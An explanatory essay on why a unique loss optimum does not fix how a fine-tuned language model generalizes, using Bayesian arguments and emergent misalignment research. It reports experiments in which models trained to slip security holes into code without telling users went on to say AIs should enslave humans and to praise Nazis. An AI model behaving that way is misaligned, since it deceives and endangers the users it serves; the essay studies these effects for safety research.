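# Why a unique optimal posterior does not settle how a model generalizes from narrow data

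## What log loss determines and what it leaves open

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical weights so that the text that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right word a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.303 nats. Average log loss over a source of data is lowest when, and only when, the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

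Some arguments for safe AI rely on this kind of uniqueness. If every question has exactly one optimal answer, a sufficiently well-trained predictor must give that answer, which leaves no room for behavior its designers did not intend. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make this point about their proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They warn that if a query had several equally valid answers, the system could influence events through the remaining "degrees of freedom". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore require a training objective with a single minimizer.

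The claim is partly right, but how far it holds depends on which quantity has the unique optimum and which questions the training data cover. Both matter most when developers fine-tune a general model on examples from one narrow field, because most of the questions users later ask it fall outside those examples.

### Training stages and Bayesian terms

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text by many writers. Later, in supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of prompts paired with the responses they want. The objective is still log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of the recorded response, but the data may shrink to a few thousand examples on one subject. Reinforcement learning uses a different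 objective, which rewards a model according to how its outputs score, so the derivation below does not carry over to it directly.

In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the weight each hypothesis has before the data come in. Bayes' rule produces the posterior by multiplying each prior weight by the likelihood (the probability of the data under that hypothesis) and rescaling the products so that they sum to one.

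A neural network normally learns by gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Training ends at one solution, though many others would have fitted the data about equally well. Whatever makes a learner prefer one such solution over the others is called its inductive bias. For a Bayesian learner, this is the prior. Gradient descent does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule, and a network's inductive bias includes its architecture, optimizer and starting weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so a fine-tuned model's inductive bias comes largely from earlier data.

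### Splitting the loss in two

Let x stand for an input, such as a prompt, and y for an output, such as the answer. The source of the data supplies inputs with probability p(x) and, for a given input, outputs with probability p(y|x). The predictor has its own probabilities, q(y|x). Population loss is the average log loss over the whole source:

L(q) = average over x of [ sum over y of p(y|x) × (−log q(y|x)) ]

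To find the minimum, rewrite −log q(y|x) as −log p(y|x) + log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]. The two expressions are equal because the log p(y|x) terms cancel. Putting the second one into the formula gives

L(q) = average over x of H(p(·|x)) + average over x of KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))

H is the entropy, the sum over y of −p(y|x) log p(y|x). It measures how unpredictable y is given x. It does not depend on the predictor q, so training cannot reduce it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over y of p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Training can lower the loss only by lowering KL.

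Suppose that 90 percent of the recorded answers to some prompt are "yes". A predictor that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average log loss of 0.325 nats, which equals the entropy of the answers. Assigning 0.8 raises the average loss to 0.362, and assigning 0.99 raises it to 0.470. Errors in either direction increase the loss, and overconfidence can increase it substantially.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster minimizes his expected penalty only by reporting exactly what he believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Brier's own rule, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper, so log loss is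 not the only loss with a unique optimum. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that proper scoring rules have the same best forecast but can rank two imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data, and that they introduce different inductive biases in finite samples. These differences matter for trained networks because they are never perfect forecasters.

The safety argument needs a unique optimum, but log loss does not determine what the predictor does on inputs that have probability zero. The average over x weights each KL term by p(x), so where p(x) is zero, the term drops out whatever the predictor does. The general theorem has the same restriction. As Waghmare and Ziegel state it, the expected score reaches its minimum if and only if the predictor's distribution is correct for almost every x, meaning every x outside a set to which the source gives probability zero.

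The coverage of the training distribution is the set of inputs that have positive probability under it. All minimizers of population loss agree within coverage but can differ in any way outside it.

A network uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so getting the covered prompts right constrains its answers to the rest. In a small enough class of predictors the constraint is complete, as when two points determine a straight line. A large network is far more flexible, and many settings of its weights can give the same answers on one set of prompts but different answers on another. Whatever constraint remains comes from the network's inductive bias, meaning its form and the way it learns, which is not part of the formula for the loss.

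### Two predictors with the same loss

In a small example, predictors A and B both assign probability 0.9 to the correct answer on medical prompts. On all other prompts, where the correct answer is always the safe one, A assigns it 0.99 and B assigns it 0.6, so B puts 40 percent of its probability on unsafe answers.

| | Probability of the right answer, medical prompts | Probability of the safe answer, other prompts | Average loss, medical prompts only | Average loss, 1% other prompts |
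|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.1054 | 0.1044 |
| Predictor B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.1054 | 0.1094 |

If the training data contain only medical prompts, each paired with its right answer, both predictors have a loss of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats per example. Because their losses are identical on every example, no amount of such data can distinguish them. This does not depend on the figure of 0.9, since two predictors that matched the medical data perfectly could differ elsewhere by just as much.

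Now suppose 1 percent of the examples are other prompts. On each of those, A's loss is 0.010 nats and B's is 0.511, a difference of 0.501. Averaged over all examples, the gap is about 0.005 nats. A's population loss is now strictly lower than B's, but by less than 5 percent of the total.

Whether a faint preference has any effect depends on the learner and the sample. A random sample of 100 examples has a 37 percent chance of containing no other prompt, in which case the measured losses are again identical. A sample of 1,000 will contain about ten. Each multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.6 = 1.65, so ten of them favor A by about 150 to 1. An exact Bayesian learner would need a strong prior against A to outweigh that. Gradient descent instead follows the average loss, where the gap is still only 0.005 nats, and a short training run may end before that gap has much effect on the weights.

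Two predictors are loss-equivalent when their losses on the training data are equal, or too close for training to separate. A and B have exactly equal loss on the medical data. With a few other prompts mixed in, they may still be loss-equivalent in practice. Coverage is all or nothing by its formal definition, but its practical effect on training is a matter of degree.

### Population loss, empirical loss and the posterior

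Discussions of uniqueness often conflate population loss with empirical loss. Nobody can compute population loss, the quantity discussed so far, because nobody has the whole source of the data. Training uses empirical loss, which is the average log loss over the finite set of training examples.

The decomposition also holds for empirical loss, with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. But empirical loss constrains answers only on the prompts in the file, not on all medical prompts. A table that stored the training examples and returned arbitrary answers to everything else would minimize it. Even on the prompts in the file, the optimum may be wrong. Suppose that doctors would answer "yes" to some question 90 percent of the time, and that the file contains the question once, with the answer "yes". The predictor with the lowest empirical loss gives "yes" a probability of 1.

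The standard statistical way around this is to restrict the class of predictors. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that if the class has a few parameters and contains the true distribution, minimizing the average score over a sample gives good estimates under suitable regularity conditions. With log loss, this is the classical method of maximum likelihood. The restriction rules out predictors that the data alone cannot. Large networks restrict the class much less, and their empirical loss generally has many minimizers or near-minimizers.

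In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracies on ordinary test images clustered around 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also gave a simpler example, a simulated epidemic whose early case counts determine only the growth rate. Pairs of transmission rate and infectious period with the same growth rate fitted those counts identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

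The Bayesian posterior is unique in a different and stronger way. For a fixed prior and data set, Bayes' rule gives one number for each query. The only formal requirement, stated in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, is that the prior must give positive probability to the data together with the context of the query. Otherwise the calculation divides zero by zero. The result is unique whether there are ten examples or ten million, even for queries on which the data have no bearing.

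A posterior prediction can be unique without being true. If a Bayesian considers A and B the only possible hypotheses and gives them equal prior weight, the weights stay equal after any number of medical examples, because both hypotheses give those examples the same likelihood. The predicted probability of a safe answer on other prompts is then the average of 0.99 and 0.6, which is 0.795. With prior odds of nine to one for A, it is 0.951, and with nine to one for B, it is 0.639. Each of these is the unique posterior prediction for its prior, and the medical data contribute nothing to the differences between them. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the posterior can be mistaken under a bad prior or too little data.

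This distinction matters for the safety argument because a proof that the posterior is unique does not carry over to a network trained on empirical loss, whose objective may have many optima. Even when the posterior is the training objective's only minimizer, whatever the data leave open depends on the choice of prior.

### What unlimited data can settle

Under suitable conditions, enough data removes the ambiguity that a finite data set leaves, but only on the prompts the data covers. The common shorthand that the solution is "unique in the limit" omits this restriction. A million medical examples, or infinitely many, reduce the sampling error on medical prompts but still leave every other prompt with zero weight in the loss.

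Theorems on Bayesian consistency sometimes give the opposite impression, but they hold only under certain conditions. Joseph Doob proved the most general of them in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out its assumptions: the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, the data are drawn independently from the distribution that this hypothesis specifies, and different hypotheses specify different distributions of data (identifiability). Under these assumptions, the posterior concentrates around the true hypothesis with probability 1 as the amount of data grows.

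The phrase "with probability 1" refers to the prior's own probabilities, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. A prior that puts all its weight on a single hypothesis satisfies the theorem, but its posterior is correct only if that hypothesis is true. Miller regards this as a complaint about bad priors. With a finite number of parameters and a prior that spreads its weight everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. But he grants that nobody can tell in advance whether a given hypothesis is an exception, and that in models with infinitely many parameters the exceptions can be very numerous even under a prior that seems well chosen. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) recounts that examples of such failures persuaded many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for models with infinitely many parameters.

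According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), Schwartz's 1965 theorem guarantees convergence at every true hypothesis whose Kullback-Leibler neighborhoods all have positive prior weight, provided that suitable statistical tests exist. This improved on earlier results because one can check these conditions for a particular hypothesis instead of assuming that it is not an exception.

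These results do not help choose between A and B. The two hypotheses specify the same distribution of data on medical prompts, so identifiability fails and Doob's theorem does not apply. Schwartz's neighborhoods are defined by the distance between data distributions, which is zero for A and B on medical data. Adding 1 percent of non-medical prompts makes the hypotheses distinguishable again. This wider coverage restores the guarantee, which more medical data alone would not do.

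David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under a condition called absolute continuity, the forecasts of two people with different priors who watch the same stream of data will converge. *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from the open quantitative economics project QuantEcon, gives the theorem and a proof. Let P and Q be the two people's probabilities for the whole infinite stream. Absolute continuity requires that any event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the future, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, goes to zero. If P and Q give probability 0 to exactly the same events, this also happens with probability 1 under P.

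In the lecture's running example a skeptic and an optimist watch a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. At the start the skeptic puts the chance of heads at 0.11 and the optimist at 0.89. After 600 flips their forecasts for the next flip differ by about 0.01. Their forecasts for the entire future are still 0.23 apart in total variation, down from 0.99, so agreement about everything comes much more slowly than agreement about the next observation. (Strictly, the theorem does not cover a coin with a fixed bias of exactly 0.65, since both observers gave that exact value probability zero. QuantEcon uses a different theorem for that case.)

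Absolute continuity is a strong assumption. When two observers' probabilities are singular, meaning that one is certain of an event that the other rules out, their forecasts can stay at the maximum distance forever. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. Vovk's *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) avoids the assumption by using a game in which a skeptic bets against both forecasters at the odds they announce. The skeptic has a strategy that guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or the skeptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

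Vovk fairly calls this asymptotic uniqueness, but it applies only to forecasts of how the same stream will continue. If the stream consists of medical prompts, A and B issue the same forecasts from the first example onward, so the distance between them is zero and the skeptic has nothing to exploit. They would still differ greatly in how safely they answer a request for computer code. Deployment often changes the stream, since users ask about whatever they like.

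Econometricians call such a case partial identification and have worked out how the posterior behaves. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) gives the example of rounded data. Someone wants the average of a quantity but has only measurements rounded down to whole numbers. If the recorded numbers average 3.2, the true average lies between 3.2 and 4.2. Unlimited records would make the 3.2 exact but would not narrow the interval. In the limit, the posterior is the prior truncated to the region the data allow.

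Earlier work that Jiang builds on puts the same point in a formula. Divide the unknowns into λ, which the data inform, and θ, on which the data have no bearing once λ is given. The posterior then factors as

p(λ, θ | data) = p(λ | data) × p(θ | λ)

As data accumulate, the first factor narrows to a point, while the second, the conditional prior, never changes. For a model fine-tuned on medicine, λ is its behavior on medical prompts and θ is its behavior on all other prompts.

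Medical data can affect predictions about other subjects through p(θ | λ) whenever the prior connects the two. If conduct in medicine and conduct elsewhere are unrelated under the prior, learning λ does not change beliefs about θ. But if people who give careless medical advice tend to be careless in general under the prior, careless medical examples will shift predictions on every subject. The prior determines the size of that shift, and further medical examples cannot correct it. A predictor makes this second kind of inference when it attributes its training text to a latent author, an unobserved writer with traits and aims.

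## A worked example: two authors who explain the same data equally well

### Why prediction rewards inferring the author

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and one sentence by a person helps predict that person's next. A reviewer who praises a hotel's breakfast in the first line is unlikely to call the rooms filthy in the third. A predictor that considers who is probably writing can give the next word a higher probability than one that uses only grammar and topic. Training on log loss therefore favors the first predictor, even if nobody labels the authors.

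Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy encyclopedia in which each article had a single author. A third of the authors believed one list of propositions, a third believed a different list, and a third believed both lists, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Halfway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for believers in the first list, the network wrote like one of those believers 89 percent of the time.

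Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favorable with 92 percent accuracy, and setting its value by hand controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs and aims, and that these affect what the models write next. The toy network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since the articles it writes contradict one another.

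Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already given the idea a mathematical form. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In their account, each pretraining document begins with a hidden concept θ, drawn from a prior p(θ), which then governs the whole text. A network that predicts such documents perfectly must respond to a prompt with a mixture:

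p(output | prompt) = sum over θ of p(output | prompt, θ) × p(θ | prompt)

Let θ* be the concept behind the examples in the prompt. After n examples, the weight of any other concept θ relative to θ* is their prior ratio multiplied by exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r converges to a negative value, this factor shrinks exponentially and the mixture concentrates on θ*.

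The proof requires θ* to be distinguishable, meaning that its predictions must differ from those of every other concept by more than the error that arises when a string of separate examples does not look like an ordinary document. Xie and colleagues also assume that θ* is among the concepts seen in pretraining and that the network has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. If two concepts give the examples equal probability, r is zero, and exp(n × 0) equals 1 for any n. The rest of the example uses this case, with authors in place of concepts.

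### From prompts to fine-tuning

In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic apply similar reasoning to post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the network then writes. They credit the underlying ideas to Andreas and several others.

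*The persona selection model* treats each training example, a prompt x with a response y, as evidence about the Assistant. The example adds weight to hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y and takes it from those that predicted something else. Training produces a posterior distribution over Assistants, which the wording of a later prompt can shift further. To predict the effect of an example, one asks what sort of character would respond to x with y.

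Xie and colleagues' theorem does not justify this step, because it describes a network with fixed weights that conditions on a prompt, as pretraining taught it to do. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the theorem does not imply that this change follows Bayes' rule.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI system does, that it is one coherent character, or that post-training cannot teach new skills. They judge the strict reading, on which fine-tuning simply conditions the pretrained predictor, to be "somewhat too strong". In one of their tests, the user announced a coin flip that would decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help with a mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text with "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across variants of the test, its pretrained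 network typically gave each side about half the probability, as a pure predictor should. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether their account will hold as post-training grows.

### The odds between two authors

Suppose that developers fine-tune a helpful model on several thousand requests for code, each paired with flawed code. Two hypotheses about the author account for the file:

- Hypothesis N (narrow): the author is the old helpful assistant, with an exception for code.
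- Hypothesis B (broad): the author is a different person, careless or hostile in everything.

One common way to choose a prior is by description length. Each hypothesis gets weight 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language. N has to spell out its exception. If that makes N ten bits longer than B, the prior odds are 2^10 = 1,024 to 1 in favor of B. (The same arithmetic can serve as an argument for safety, if a hidden agenda takes ten more bits to describe than honest prediction.)

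In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues argue that the data from their fine-tuning experiments are equally likely under a broad change of persona and under one confined to the training questions. They suggest that a penalty on complexity, acting as a prior, decides between the two. Pretraining text contains many writers with a consistent character and probably none whose character changes only for one narrow kind of question. The researchers offer this explanation after the fact and doubt that it can easily become a general method of prediction.

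Let d be the average amount, in nats per example, by which N predicts the recorded code better than B does. After n examples,

log odds of B over N = log(1,024) − n × d

With d = 0, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in B's favor, whether there are ten examples or ten million. If d is 0.001 instead, N gives a recorded answer a probability of 0.9009 when B gives it 0.9000. The odds then become even after about 6,931 examples, which is the natural logarithm of 1,024 divided by d. After 6,000 examples, they still favor B by about 2.5 to 1.

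| Examples of flawed code | Prior favors B, equal fit | Prior favors B, N fits better by 0.001 nats | Prior favors N, N fits better by 0.001 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for B | 1,024 to 1 for B | 1,024 to 1 for N |
| 1,000 | 1,024 to 1 for B | 377 to 1 for B | 2,784 to 1 for N |
| 6,000 | 1,024 to 1 for B | 2.5 to 1 for B | 413,000 to 1 for N |
| 10,000 | 1,024 to 1 for B | 22 to 1 for N | 22.6 million to 1 for N |

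The last column reverses the prior but uses the same data. N now leads throughout. If both authors fit the data equally well, its lead would stay at 1,024 to 1.

Fit matters more than the prior once the two hypotheses differ noticeably in fit. One more bit of description adds 693 examples to the crossover point, while a tenfold larger advantage in fit cuts it from 6,931 examples to 693. The 6,931 is only an average. If N is exactly right and the examples are independent, chance variation at that point has a standard deviation of about 3.7 nats. That is enough to move the odds by a factor of 40 in either direction, so two files of the same size from the same source could easily point to different authors.

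On prompts unrelated to the training data, the earlier predictor N gives the safe answer a probability of 0.99, and B gives it 0.60. The posterior prediction depends on the odds between them: it is 0.60 at 1,024 to 1 for B, 0.71 at 2.5 to 1 for B, and 0.99 with the prior reversed.

Either prior is defensible, because description length depends on the language. In a language that describes people from scratch, "a careless programmer" is shorter than "a careful person who is careless only about code". In a language that already has a word for the existing assistant, "as before, except for code" may be shorter, since B must describe a whole new character. Kolmogorov's theory of complexity guarantees that description lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Such a program is normally far longer than ten bits,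 so the guarantee is too loose to decide between the priors here. For a neural network, the nearest thing to a language is whatever pretraining has made easy to represent, and nobody can calculate description lengths in bits from that in advance.

The latent-author model therefore risks explaining any result. If fine-tuning on flawed code had left a model harmless in other domains, one could have said that most people who write insecure code are untrained, and that the model had correctly inferred an amateur author. The account predicts a result only when someone estimates, before the experiment, which kinds of author would produce the data and how common each kind is.

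### When the correct posterior favors the broad solution

The inference behind these figures is correct. If careless or hostile people wrote 1,024 of every 1,025 such files, a predictor that predicts unsafe answers from the same author on other subjects is well calibrated. The developers wanted an assistant that would write flawed code and otherwise behave as before, but the file did not specify this. With this prior, a better approximation to Bayes' rule would bring the model closer to the broad solution.

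When test images differ in kind from the training images, careful Bayesian inference can even do worse than ordinary training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, approximated the posterior over an image classifier's weights with a computationally intensive sampling method that is far more accurate than the usual shortcuts. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian classifier beat a conventionally trained one by more than 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it scored 44 percent, compared with 69 percent for the conventional one.

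Izmailov and colleagues trace such failures to weights that the data never constrain. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them always multiply zero. If the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior, and the Bayesian classifier in effect gives it a random value. When noise brightens the corners, those random weights disturb the answer. Conventional training includes a mild penalty on large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero, so the trained network ignores the corners. They propose a prior that instead keeps weights small in directions the data do not cover. Their networks did not have to infer an author, but the Bayesian classifier's answers on inputs the data did not cover again depended on the prior.

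### What examples from other domains do

Developers can also change the likelihoods by adding examples on which N and B disagree. Each safe answer to a question outside programming multiplies the odds in favor of N by 1.65, as it did for predictor A. Fourteen such answers are enough to overturn a prior of 1,024 to 1 against N, whereas the slight advantage on code took 6,931 examples. An unsafe answer outside programming shifts the odds further, toward B. It has a probability of 0.40 under B and 0.01 under N, a ratio of 40 to 1 that cancels about seven safe answers.

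When the bad examples come from several domains, the narrow hypothesis also needs more exceptions, which lowers its prior probability. If each exception takes ten bits to describe, an author who is helpful except about code, medicine, money and sports takes forty bits more than one who is careless throughout, and the prior odds favor the careless author by about a trillion to one. This fits an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in which spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment.

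Safe examples rule out only those authors who would have answered them differently. Suppose the added examples are all about cooking. They are strong evidence against B, but not against an author who is hostile on every topic except cooking. That author needs one exception, as N does, so at ten bits per exception the two have equal prior probability. If the safe examples cover cooking and travel, the hostile author needs two exceptions, and the prior favors N by 1,024 to 1. Under this kind of prior, the simplest remaining explanation shifts from a bad author to a good author with one fault as the safe examples cover more topics.

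These odds assume exact updating, but gradient descent follows the average loss. Mixing fourteen safe answers in with 6,000 pieces of code changes that average by only about 0.001 nats per example.

### How closely networks follow Bayes' rule

Experiments directly support the odds formula for learning within a prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with up to 128 questionnaire answers that a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist might give. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that kind of person would. A formula that adds log prior odds to accumulated evidence predicted the model's probabilities in held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.98. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations, worked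 like a change in the prior.

In their fit, however, n examples counted as n raised to a power below 1, so each new example added less evidence than the one before, whereas Bayes' rule counts every independent example in full. If fine-tuning had the same property with an illustrative power of 0.8, the crossover in the worked example would move from about 6,900 examples to about 63,000. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites other work that questions the Bayesian reading of in-context learning. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's forecasts must not drift, on average, as the forecaster adds data drawn from those same forecasts, a condition that language models violate.

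Fine-tuning departs further from the ideal, because gradient descent returns one set of weights rather than a list of hypotheses with their odds. Suppose the odds between N and B are even. An exact Bayesian averages them, which again gives the safe answer a probability of 0.795 on every unrelated prompt. A procedure that draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior gives 0.99 in half of its training runs and 0.60 in the other half. A procedure that always picks the likelier hypothesis follows it in every run, however small its lead. A network's weights can also encode a mixture of personas, as Marks and colleagues suppose, so the network's behavior alone may not reveal which of these procedures training resembles. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help distinguish them.

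The best evidence for the random-draw picture comes from small networks. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network in each experiment and recorded how each copy labeled a set of test items. It compared these frequencies with an estimate of the Bayesian posterior, in which the prior is the chance that random weights produce a given set of labels. The two agreed closely, though the optimizer and batch size made smaller differences. A later paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues), varied the prior by changing the network's architecture and again accurately predicted the results of training. But all these networks started from random weights, while a fine-tuned model starts from a single pretrained solution. Solutions close to that starting point have an advantage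 that the random-weights prior does not capture.

Fine-tuning may damage the personas as well as reweight them. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about morality. After training on insecure code, the share of answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent in GPT-4o, and the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75 percent across four model families. If the training had only moved the Assistant toward a darker character, the other characters should have stayed as distinct and consistent as before. Training on secure code did much of the same damage, with 48 percent extreme answers in GPT-4o and a 60 percent average loss of consistency. Most of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning itself. But insecure code made it worse in every family, which reweighting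 the personas alone does not predict.

### Author inference or a preference for simple changes

A rival explanation appeals to the training process instead of inferred authors. Gradient descent may be biased toward weight changes that are small or easy to find, and a change that makes a model careless everywhere may be simpler than one that makes it careless only about code. Researchers who trained both general and narrow solutions on bad medical advice measured biases of this kind in efficiency and stability. The two explanations overlap because pretraining on human text makes human characters easy for a network to represent, so switching from one familiar character to another may itself be the simple change. They still predict different results when an experimenter varies one factor at a time.

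Which layers are trained can affect how a model generalizes, even when the evidence about the author is the same. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice. They plotted the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain against the rate in another domain, on a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 100 percent. For any pair of domains, models trained in many different ways fell close to one straight line, whose slope measures how fast the behavior spreads as the model learns it. Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. In one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the slope from medical to sports advice was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole network and 0.69 for the last three.

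The data were the same in each comparison, so part of the bias comes from the network rather than the author. A defender of author inference could reply that freezing most layers keeps training from reaching some authors and so changes the prior. The simplest version of the rival explanation also fits the results poorly. Weight decay, which directly penalizes large weights, changed the slopes by at most 0.13 in the largest model tested. And when Mukherjee and colleagues instead trained models to flatter users, the flattery spread almost completely to other domains whichever layers they trained.

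Marks and colleagues cite a finding that adding descriptions of malign AI behavior to pretraining data leads to assistants that behave worse. Both explanations fit this finding, because the extra text makes bad characters more probable and also makes bad conduct easier to represent. A sharper test would pretrain two models on the same passages and change only which writer each passage is attributed to. In one corpus, the people who write careless code would also give careless medical advice. In the other, the passages would be shuffled among writers, so that carelessness on one subject would not predict carelessness on another. If models generalize by inferring the author, training on bad code should lead to bad medical advice in the first model and much less of it in the second. If they prefer simple changes regardless of authorship, the two models should differ little.

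The explanations also differ on which traits should spread together. If a model infers an author, narrow training should also give it the other traits of that kind of person. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tests this with constitutions, written sets of principles, that express different ethical outlooks. Training on only two safety categories, harassment and illegal activity, made models safer in categories left out of the training data. Each outlook should also have produced its own pattern of answers on other questions, but some outlooks carried over much better than others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of OpenAI's o3-mini rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned personas such as "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning far more often than versions rewarded for correct advice. This favors author inference, although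 the models were trained with reinforcement learning and the remarks may accompany the change in behavior without causing it.

The most direct test keeps the flawed code but has the user ask for insecure code. A helpful author would comply, so the code no longer counts against N, and author inference predicts that the misconduct will spread much less. However, a model that already tends to write insecure code on request has less to learn from these examples, so its weights change less, and a preference for small changes could produce the same result. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing models whose weights have changed by similar amounts.

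## Insecure code: the same answers under different requests

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and several co-authors ran this test in early 2025, as one control in the experiment for which they coined the term "emergent misalignment". The term means broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples.

### The experiment

According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Evans (2025), in his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, calls this malicious because the user seems to be a novice who might run the code. The training used supervised fine-tuning with log loss. The data covered only a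 narrow band of coding requests and contained no opinions, life advice or questions about people.

The team then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what they thought about humans and AIs. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. In some, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazis or presented dangerous activities as helpful tips. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers. Models trained on only 500 distinct examples showed little misalignment.

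The 20 percent is a high estimate, because the team picked those eight questions for the interesting behavior they brought out. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. But Evans reports substantially higher rates for the newer GPT-4.1.

Evans also describes results for base models, which have had pretraining but no training as assistants. After fine-tuning on insecure code, these models answered every question with more code, so the team wrapped each question in a template that resembled a coding request. In that format, the base models were more misaligned than the assistant models. This counts against the idea, which some people had suspected, that the misalignment is a side effect of assistant training because teaching a model a good character also makes the opposite character easy to bring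 out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports further evidence against it: a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. Whatever favors the broad solution therefore seems to be largely in place by the end of pretraining.

Results for other models are less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two random seeds for each. They had the models finish 240 neutral sentences and graded the endings from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the gap in average score between the secure-code and insecure-code versions.

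| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (pretraining only) | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base (pretraining only) | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models did not show the effect. The gap for GPT-4o was 2.38 points. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, and both models that showed the effect consistently had more than 200 billion parameters.

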